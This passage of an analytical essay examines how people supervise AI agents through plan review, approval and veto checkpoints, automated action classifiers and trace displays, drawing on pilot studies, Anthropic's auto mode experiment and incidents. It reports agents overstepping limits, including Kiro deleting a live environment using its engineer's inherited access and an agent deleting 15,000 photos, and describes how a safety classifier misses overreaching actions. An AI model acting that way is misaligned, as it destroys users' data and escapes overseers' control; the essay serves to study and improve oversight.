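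The plan remained useful after the drive. NASA's map lays the rover's actual path over the planned one, and a tool shown in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* displays the paths the rover considered and why it chose one. If a drive went badly, the engineers could use these to work out whether the waypoint was badly placed or the rover had taken a bad path to it.

### What people change in a plan

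Mozannar and colleagues tested their system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a language model playing the user. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user had notes on each question, including a person's plan for solving it, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no notes but ran on a more capable model.

Plan review accounts for an unknown part of this gain, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer if the agent didn't give one. In the version with notes, the user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks. The result still suggests that the reviewer's knowledge matters, because the better-informed user helped more even though it ran on the weaker model.

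The study with 12 real people gives a better idea of what reviewers do. Each participant supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and pricing the aquarium passes. Seven edited a plan before the work began, usually to add a personal preference. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three complained that it hadn't adopted their changes.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user keep changing the plan as results come in. It is a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes steps, such as searching for papers and then summarising their methods. The user can rewrite a step, take it over, correct its result, and run the later steps again. Sixteen researchers used it on open questions from their own projects, and also used a chat window connected to the same agent.

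Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa, added 12 and deleted four. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. The chat window had no editable plan and no way to run one step at a time, so it's unclear from this comparison which of these features helped. One participant said that when a chat goes wrong, "there's no concrete steps that it's following" to go back to.

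Neither study planted errors in the plans, so neither measured how many errors a reviewer would catch. The edits show that people edit plans to specify what they want, often after reading the plan made them think of it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. This is plausible, especially as most testers in the company's experiment approved a dangerous command when it appeared as a single request. But the gap is hard to interpret. Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections, and most single requests probably deserve approval because they are for safe, routine commands.

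A rejected plan may also be a first draft. If users eventually accept a plan for every task, a 39% rejection rate means about 0.64 rejections per accepted plan (0.39/0.61). One round of refinement on roughly two tasks in three would produce that figure even if no plan contained an error. Someone who sends a plan back to ask for a different layout is controlling the work, but hasn't shown that they would notice a step that deletes the wrong folder. Anthropic would have to compare the rejected plans with their replacements to see whether users were catching errors or refining drafts.

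### Whether reviewers catch a flawed plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave people plans with known flaws. They had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated errands. Some could edit the plan and some couldn't, and within each group some could also step in while the agent carried it out. Three of the initial plans were sound and three were flawed. The table covers the people who could not step in later:

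| Errand | Initial plan | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% |
| Return flight | Sound | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% |

When the researchers included the people who could step in later, editing made a statistically significant difference only for the currency exchanges, where it helped, and the alarms, where it did harm.

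The plan for the currency exchanges put both transactions in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped one of the transactions. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the editor had a button for splitting a step. Yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce the right result. Most of those who could edit it didn't fix it. One participant said they left most plans alone because "they looked fine".

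He et al. also measured calibrated trust, which means trusting a sound plan or distrusting a flawed one. It ranged from 75% to 97% for errands that began with sound plans and from 3% to 27% for those that began with flawed ones. The low figures somewhat exaggerate people's gullibility, because the measure counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake even though the agent got the right result from the unedited plan 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

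A review can therefore make the results worse overall even if it repairs some plans. Let *p* be the share of plans with a serious flaw, *q* the chance that a review turns such a failure into a success, and *h* the chance that it turns a success into a failure when the plan was sound. Reviewing improves the results only if

$$p\,q > (1-p)\,h$$

Using the currency exchanges and the alarms as the two kinds of plan gives a *q* of about 0.10 and an *h* of about 0.20, so more than two thirds of the plans would have to be flawed before editing did more good than harm. Among people who could also step in during the work, *q* was 0.13 and *h* was 0.07, which lowers the threshold to just over a third.

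These people were editing a stranger's errands in an unfamiliar format, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model. Someone who knows the task should have a higher *q*, and a better model should be less easily confused by an edit. But better models also write fewer flawed plans, so *p* falls and the reviewer has to be more careful not to spoil good ones. An operator can avoid some of that harm by asking about a doubtful step instead of rewriting it. The formula also counts every failure equally, though preventing the loss of one database may justify causing several badly set alarms.

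The researchers graded all three flawed plans as covering what the user had asked for. The experiment therefore didn't include a sensible-looking plan for the wrong goal, which may be harder to catch than a plan that breaks a rule from the tutorial. For example, the operator might have to notice that "archive the old files" has become "remove the old files" in the third of nine steps.

### When the work departs from the plan

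Even a sound plan describes only what the agent proposes to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent actually did, and judged the result partly by the plan's quality. One developer looked only at the plan and the end result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." Skipping the intermediate steps saves a lot of reading. Most of these developers gave their agents small tasks, which limits the risk.

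An agent can still fail at an errand after someone has reviewed its plan. He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the agent had a high-quality plan, and the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly all of these failures came from a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount, or from a step for which the agent produced no valid action. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who hadn't edited the plan, the success rate was 6% for those who let the agent carry it out alone and 23% for those who could step in. Newer agents follow plans much better, but the PocketOS deletion shows that a recent one can still improvise, with disastrous results.

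Agents can also forget the plan during long tasks. *The Work Behind Delegation* quotes a developer who called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers in that study kept the plan visible as they worked instead of relying on the agent to remember it. Storing the approved plan outside the conversation would also protect it from the kind of compaction that seems to have dropped Summer Yue's condition about her inbox.

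A program can then compare the work with the stored plan. If the approved steps include no deletions, it can halt the agent at its first attempted deletion, without any judgement of whether the deletion is sensible. This restores something close to the alarm on the nurse's waypoint list. The check can catch actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting, paying or sending, but it can't detect that a summary leaves out the main point.

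Somebody also has to decide which departures from the plan need a new review. In Magentic-UI, a coordinating model checks at each round whether the plan still works and, if it doesn't, writes a new one for the user to approve. This suits obstacles such as a sold-out product, but it is a poor safeguard against an interpretation error, because the model that misinterpreted the goal also assesses progress towards it. A review triggered by a fixed limit on cost, delay or the number of files affected doesn't depend on that assessment.

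Users will tire of having to approve every small change. Three of the people who tried Magentic-UI found it excessive to approve a new plan after they had asked for the change themselves. On Mars, the keep-in zones avoided this by letting the rover change its path freely on ground the mission had marked out beforehand. The office worker could likewise let the agent send invoices in any order and at any time that day, but only to addresses already in the accounts.

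A plan that was right when the operator approved it can also become outdated during the work. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who discovered a missing step during the work couldn't add it, because the plan was fixed by then. Cocoa's users could add steps, and the system also triggered a revision 14 times. Ten of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI changed a plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

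An operator can look for some of these problems in advance by asking about events that aren't in the plan. The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had briefed their plans back and still often responded to surprises in ways their commander hadn't intended. Before approving the invoices, the office worker could ask what the agent will do if a customer has already paid or the price list is out of date. If it answers that it would estimate the new prices and send the invoices anyway, she has found a misunderstanding that the planned steps wouldn't have revealed.

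## Approvals, vetoes and questions during the work

Suppose an office worker has approved her agent's plan for sending the month's 40 invoices, and the agent has started work. The plan can't cover everything that might go wrong, and she doesn't want to watch every invoice go out. She can set checkpoints, where work pauses, or can be halted, while a person or an automated check decides whether it continues.

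### Four kinds of checkpoint

If an operator has to approve each action, the agent prepares an invoice, shows it to her and waits. If she only has a veto, the agent tells her that the invoice will go out in ten minutes and sends it unless she objects. American officers do much the same when they report what they intend to do and then do it. Approval and veto are neighbouring levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*.

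She could also rely on the agent to stop and ask her when it is unsure, for instance when a customer has two addresses. Or an automated reviewer could check every invoice, approve most of them and send her the ones it can't settle.

| Checkpoint | Who decides whether she looks | If she doesn't respond | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Nobody, since she has to look at everything | The work waits | Those she approves by mistake |
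| Action unless vetoed | She does | The action goes ahead | Those she misses or never looks at |
| Question from the agent | The agent | That step waits | Those the agent is sure about, and those she answers wrongly |
| Automated reviewer | The reviewer | Blocked actions stay blocked | Those the reviewer passes |

Approval sounds much safer than a veto, but the difference depends on how good she is at spotting errors. Let *q* be the chance that she recognises a wrong invoice when she looks at it, and *s* the chance that she looks within the ten minutes. The share of wrong invoices that go out is then

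$$1 - q \ \text{ with approval}, \qquad 1 - s\,q \ \text{ with a veto}$$

If *s* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9, approval lets 10% of the wrong invoices through and a veto lets through 55%. If *q* is only 0.1, the figures are 90% and 95%, so requiring approval holds up half of her correct invoices to stop only another 5% of the wrong ones.

A veto also requires her to decide when she has seen enough to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in 1999 for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. They put four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot in front of a mock radar display and gave them incidents to solve under the proposed rules. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb, so nobody knew its altitude or where it meant to land.

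One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming traffic at once, which another said would be "a mad scramble". Taking control of only the nearest aircraft could make things worse, because nobody would know what the ones behind them would do. Eventually someone asked whether they had to do anything at all, and the group never agreed on an answer. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, a controller has too little evidence to justify taking over, and by the time the evidence is good, there may be no useful way to intervene. A discussion among six people looking at a still picture can't show how often controllers would fail, but the same dilemma arises outside aviation, as it does for the office worker who sees one odd price on the third invoice.

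### What sets off a checkpoint

Someone also has to choose what triggers a checkpoint.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Pause every half hour | All 40 invoices go out in the first five minutes |
| Phase | Pause when the invoices are ready, before sending any | The error arises during sending |
| Risk | Pause if a total is over $10,000 | Forty small errors stay under the limit |
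| Irreversibility | Pause before any step that nobody can undo | The agent picks the wrong price list, which is easy to undo, and builds everything on it |
| Uncertainty | Pause when the agent is unsure | The agent is sure and wrong |

An elapsed-time trigger suits a courier robot better than a software agent, which can delete a database in nine seconds. For the invoices, the phase trigger is probably the best single option, because the operator can review the whole batch at once before any invoice is sent.

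Requiring approval only for irreversible actions has the advantage that such actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. However, the company's model Claude judged each action from its own context, without seeing what happened afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list classes 115 of 536 tools as irreversible. Both figures can be right, since agents may use the other tools far more often, but a designer who adopts the stricter labels should expect more than eight prompts per 1,000 actions.

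An alarm based on risk or uncertainty needs a threshold. According to Dekker and Woods, designers typically set such alarms to go off too early or too late. An early alarm flags things that the supervisor could have told the machine were harmless, and a late one leaves the supervisor with a situation that is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target. For example, a courier robot with a seizing wheel could report how much of its steering capacity it was using, long before it ran out.

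An uncertainty trigger depends on the agent detecting when it is likely to be wrong. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents often never detected their first mistake, so they couldn't ask about it.

### Pilots who gave their consent

Human-factors researchers call approval of each action "management by consent". Olson and Sarter (2001) tested it in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* with thirty Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each scenario contained a different conflict, and the pilots could refuse the automation's proposed actions.

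Some of these were goal conflicts, in which the instruction itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the instruction was fine but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried out the instruction in an undesirable way. In the terms used for robots and agents, a goal conflict resembles a specification error and an implementation conflict is closer to a route error.

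The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are so easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they asked. In some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. A pilot who changes the runway checks that the new one is correct but has no reason to open the list of restrictions, so he doesn't see that it is empty. Someone who approves an agent's command is likely to read it the same way, checking for what they asked for and not for what else the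 command will do.

Making consent easier can also make it less informed. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, a system automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice when an order to "descend" gave an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed, some of them tried to fix an autopilot they assumed was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand is tedious, but it gives a pilot a reason to compare the new altitude with the current one.

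Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The effect of low trust is surprising, because we would expect a suspicious pilot to check more. It suggests that warning people not to trust a machine won't necessarily make them better at checking it.

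The researchers put a conflict in every scenario, far more than pilots meet in normal flying, so the results can't show how often pilots miss conflicts at work. But frequent conflicts should have made these pilots more alert, and they still missed many.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a much larger test of approval in 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before each command that could change something. The company wanted to compare their answers with those of "auto mode", an automated reviewer that decides for them.

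A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

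Testers blocked 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed permission from both a tester and the automated reviewer, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the reviewer would have blocked alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%.

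Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but it can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command, or how many testers reached 50 prompts.

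The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them more careless than a developer at work, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The company also has an obvious interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its paying individuals and teams, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. An independent study with developers working on their own code might well find a smaller gap, but it would be unlikely to reverse one this size, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

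Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work.

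Many users would not have approved actions carefully anyway. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version of auto mode sorted an agent's actions. Reading and searching files went ahead without review. So did edits to project files, because the user could inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier, a language model that allowed or blocked each action based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. The first check was quick and leaned towards blocking, and anything it blocked got a second, longer check.

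When the classifier upholds a block, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decisions. But it also doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

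A classifier that reviews agents' actions was tested on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier can therefore misinterpret a vague instruction in the same way as the agent it reviews.

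Auto mode does better when the request is specific. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only billing access, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

This arrangement limits what the user can correct, because actions that the reviewer repeatedly blocks are brought to a person, but actions that it wrongly allows are not. The user may therefore learn where the reviewer is too strict without learning where it is too lenient. Someone could check for excessive leniency by reviewing a random sample of the allowed actions. Anthropic describes auto mode as no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

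### Harmless steps towards the wrong end

The experiment tested whether people and auto mode could recognise one dangerous command, but there may be no such command when an agent has misunderstood the goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "archive the customers who have left." The agent counts anyone who hasn't bought anything for 12 months as having left. It reads the customer table, writes a script in the project folder, tests it on a copy of the data, moves 900 records to the archive, and takes those customers off the mailing list. But some of them are still customers, with contracts they renew every two years.

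The mistake is in one line of the script, which uses 12 months to mean "left". Auto mode wouldn't review the script or the reading. The trial run is good practice, the user asked for the records to be moved, and updating the mailing list seems to follow from the move. A person approving each step would see five sensible requests in a row, and might feel surer after the fifth than after the first.

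Auto mode's classifier reads earlier actions as well as the current one, so it might detect an agent drifting away from its task. But its default rules concern destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, bypassing reviews and interfering with other people's work. Archiving the wrong customers on request breaks none of them. Anthropic's published tests don't include tasks of this kind, so we can't infer from the 89% how auto mode would do on them, or from the testers' 13.6% how people would do.

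People may have an advantage here, because the user may recognise some of the customers' names, while the classifier has no information about them. A checkpoint after the trial run could show her 20 of the 900 customers, along with the rule that picked them. She would look once instead of five times, and would judge whether the result matched what she wanted instead of whether a command was dangerous.

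### How supervision changes with experience

People who use an agent a lot tend to stop approving its actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted it more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

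Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving its actions to monitoring them. This is plausible, though part of the rise in interruptions may occur because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead. The program also required manual approval by default at the time, so newcomers were following its settings as much as their own preference.

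Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study didn't count the errors that users failed to interrupt. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will monitor an agent closely for that long.

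The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
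| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Offering a choice and clarifying a request are the most useful for preventing interpretation errors, because they show the user that the request had more than one reading. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have asked some unnecessary questions and carried on in other cases where it should have stopped. Claude also classified both the interruptions and the stops.

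### A question about a school bus

A machine can send the right question at the right moment and still receive a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating such a case in Austin, Texas, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the agency's preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Several other drivers passed the bus in the meantime. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

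Before the agent answered, the car had correctly recognised that it might be facing a school bus, stopped, and waited. The human check then made the outcome worse. The NTSB hasn't yet said why the agent was wrong. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once, and a "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active.

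The car also acted on a single answer. Suppose its software had put the chance that the bus was loading at 90%, and that remote agents answer correctly 98% of the time (both numbers are invented). After a "no", the chance that the bus is loading is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

That is far too high to drive past children. A "no" from another agent would lower it to about 0.4%, provided the two agents' mistakes were independent. They wouldn't be if both agents were looking at the same unclear video. A second opinion would add some seconds of waiting, and a wrong "yes" would have caused a delay not much longer than that, so it makes sense to require more evidence for going than for staying put.

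*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, examines how seven companies, including Waymo, use remote staff. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the figures come from the companies. All seven told his office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it.

The companies that gave average one-way signal delays reported between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500. Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. However, most remote staff only advise the car, although Tesla's can also drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. When a car has stopped to wait for an answer, a quarter of a second hardly matters. The time a person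 needs to understand an unfamiliar street probably matters much more, but the report has no figures for it.

About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this unsafe, and a foreign driving test may well omit when to stop for an American school bus. But the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving all the jobs to the United States wouldn't have prevented it. Whether the agent had an American licence isn't public.

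All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rate of wrong answers is closer to one in a hundred, which would be alarming, or one in ten million, which might be acceptable.

Several companies design their cars to pull over or stop if they can't reach anyone in time. This is the right default, because the car then ends up somewhere safe when no one replies. It doesn't protect against a wrong reply given quickly and confidently.

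### Kiro's inherited authority

In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live environment and caused a 13-hour outage. It got past a two-person check because it had inherited its engineer's access.

Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It calls the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. By its account, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted it about the problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to the company, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

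Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have typed the same commands, but engineers often hesitate or tell a colleague before deleting a live environment. A role with too much access can be harmless for years because the person who holds it never thinks to use the extra access. It becomes dangerous when an agent inherits it, because the agent may try anything the system permits to fix a bug.

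The accounts differ on how strict the two-person rule was. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that such changes would normally have needed a second person's approval. Amazon lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards it added afterwards. Both could be true if review was normal practice but the system didn't enforce it for this role.

Giving the agent its own identity, with fewer permissions than the engineer, would keep it from passing as a person. The company would then have to decide who counts as the second person. If the engineer can approve the agent's change, only one person has looked at it, and that person set the task and may share the agent's assumptions. To keep the protection of the old two-person rule, the agent and its engineer have to count as one person, and a colleague has to approve the change.

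A later incident at Amazon shows why this matters even when a person makes the change. After a series of outages on its shopping site, the company said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that only one had involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Asking that engineer to approve the action would have achieved nothing, because the engineer already believed the advice. A colleague who knew that the wiki was out of date might have stopped the change. Amazon denied reports that it had responded with new approval requirements.

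### Whether to make approval compulsory

The case for compulsory approval is that the agent does nothing unless someone approves it. It also doesn't require anyone to predict how the agent will go wrong, and it makes a named person answerable for the decision. Amazon blamed user error for the Kiro outage, but its response suggests that it still sees some value in compulsory approval.

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather have regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells agents that are worth more the less they interrupt. But Wang and colleagues, who sell no such product, also found failures among their 695 incidents that an approval checkpoint would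 miss, and they want controls between full delegation and approving every step.

The two sides are partly talking about different approvals. A rough way to compare them is to say that a review is worth its cost *c* if

$$p\,q\,H > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *H* the cost of the harm. The rates at which the testers and auto mode catch harmful commands come from Anthropic's experiment, and all the other numbers below are invented.

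For a routine command, let *p* be one in 10,000 and *H* $1,000. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, a review is worth about 1.4 cents, while five seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour costs about 8 cents. For the deletion of live data, let *p* be one in 100 and *H* $100,000. A review at the same rate is now worth $136, while ten minutes of the developer's time costs $10. So requiring approval for a few actions can be well worth it even if reviewers miss most of the errors.

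Requiring approval for everything else could make reviewers catch fewer errors in those few approvals. If detection falls from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulate, reviewing the deletion is worth $170 early in the session and $50 after a long run of routine requests. This is the best argument against requiring approval for every action, and it applies even if nobody finds the prompts annoying.

Adding an automated reviewer lowers the value of human review. If auto mode has already blocked 89% of the harmful deletions and people catch only 5% of the rest, as the testers did, human review is worth less than $6 and no longer pays for itself. Review by a colleague who knows the system and catches 40% of the rest would be worth about $44, so who does the review then matters more than whether a rule requires it.

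If a law requires only that a person approve, a click from either of these reviewers satisfies it. The law could instead list the actions that need approval, require someone other than the person who set the task to approve them, and make companies measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

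## What a display must show for errors to be found

The user who lost 15 years of family photographs had approved a kind of action, but he couldn't see which files Claude Cowork was deleting.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, let an AI agent delete "temporary office files" from his wife's desktop, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent deleted a folder that held more than 15,000 photographs, a loss that AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates to 7 February 2026. The agent reported the mistake itself. In its message, quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, it blamed a script that ran a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The command ran through the terminal, a window for typed commands, so the files never appeared in the Trash.

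If the agent's account is right, this was an execution error. Showing Davidov the command beforehand might not have helped, because a delete command names a folder without listing its contents. A line such as "delete the folder 'photos' (15,000 files)" would have contradicted the assumption that the folder was empty, and he could have understood it without knowing any commands.

He got the files back through an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the agent had reported only that the desktop was tidy, and his wife hadn't looked for the photographs until April, the copies would probably have been gone.

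### An error in plain sight

Showing the operator everything doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an office worker's agent is preparing the month's 40 invoices and keeps this log (all the details are invented):

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 9:00:02 | Opened the customer list: 40 customers |
| 9:00:05 | Opened the price list: 18 products |
| 9:00:09 | Opened November's orders: 212 orders |
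| 9:00:14 | Matched orders to customers by name: 209 matched, 3 skipped |
| 9:00:20 | Calculated tax |
| 9:00:31 | Wrote 40 invoices |
| 9:00:33 | Compared invoices with matched orders: totals agree |
| 9:00:40 | Checked email addresses: 40 valid |
| 9:00:52 | Placed 40 emails in the outbox |
| 9:00:53 | Finished: all invoices ready |

One customer has changed its name, so three of its orders will go unbilled. Every line of the log is accurate, but only half of one line shows the error, and several reassuring lines follow it. The comparison at 9:00:33 succeeded because it left out the same three orders. A careful reader would probably find the error in a ten-line log. But the coding sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had a median of 59 actions, and many had far more.

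The worker could judge the work more easily from a display organised around what she needs to know:

| What she needs to see | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| The agent's current reading of the goal | Bill the November orders that match a name on the customer list |
| Progress | 209 of 212 orders billed |
| Assumptions | Orders without a matching name need no invoice |
| Departures from the plan | The plan covered every order; three are missing |
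| Pending actions | 40 emails go out at 9:10 unless she stops them |
| Evidence of the result | Invoices total $83,450; orders in the accounts total $86,110 |

Several of these lines expose the same mistake, which helps because the agent may get some of them wrong. It can't list an assumption it doesn't realise it has made, and if it has misread the goal, it may still restate it in the user's own words, which hides the misreading. The totals are harder to get wrong, provided the display takes the second figure directly from the accounts.

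Showing pending actions matters most when operators have little time to correct them. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an attacker gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and prompted the agent to transfer funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

A robot can show some of this by how it moves, for example by swinging its arm early towards the object it has inferred is the target. Software agents have no such motion, so their users depend on what the designer puts on the screen.

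### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

An agent's trace is the record of its steps that a user can inspect, often with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets people edit an agent's plan.

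In the first study, people used the standard trace to follow the same pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks as in the study of plan editing. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

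People found the trace wordy and hard to return to after doing something else, so the researchers tried three shorter designs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions. A citation design explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification design listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. People looked at finished tasks and decided whether the answers were correct.

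| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

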